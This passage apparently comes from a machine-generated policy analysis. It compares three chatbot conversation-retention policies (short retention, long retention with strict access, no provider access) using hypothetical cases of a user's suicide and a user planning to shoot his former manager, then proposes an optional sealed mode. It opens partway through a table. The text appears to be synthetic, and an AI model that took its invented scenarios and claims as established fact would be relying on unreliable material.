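| Short retention, strong notice | Account data only, unless police had the chat preserved in time | At most the 30 days before the company began preserving the chats | Staff can alert the police, with little history to help them judge the threat | Limiting what anyone can learn about the user |
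| Long retention, strict access | The conversation | All six months, probably under a protective order | Staff can alert the police and check earlier chats for signs of planning | Accountability |
| No provider access | Account data only | Nothing from the company; perhaps copies on the son's phone | The chatbot can refuse to help and urge him to stop, but nobody can warn the manager | Confidentiality |

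The second policy serves the parents best, but the company would have to protect three years of every user's conversations from hackers, even though very few users will ever be involved in a lawsuit. The first is a better default for ordinary use, as long as the company starts preserving a user's chats as soon as it learns of a death or a serious threat. But if it learned of the son's suicide two months later, it would be too late to preserve his chats.

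A company could also combine the first policy with an optional sealed mode for questions about health or law. Someone with an embarrassing symptom could ask about it without the company keeping a record. But the company could not check what people used the mode for, and the man who planned to shoot his former manager could use it too.
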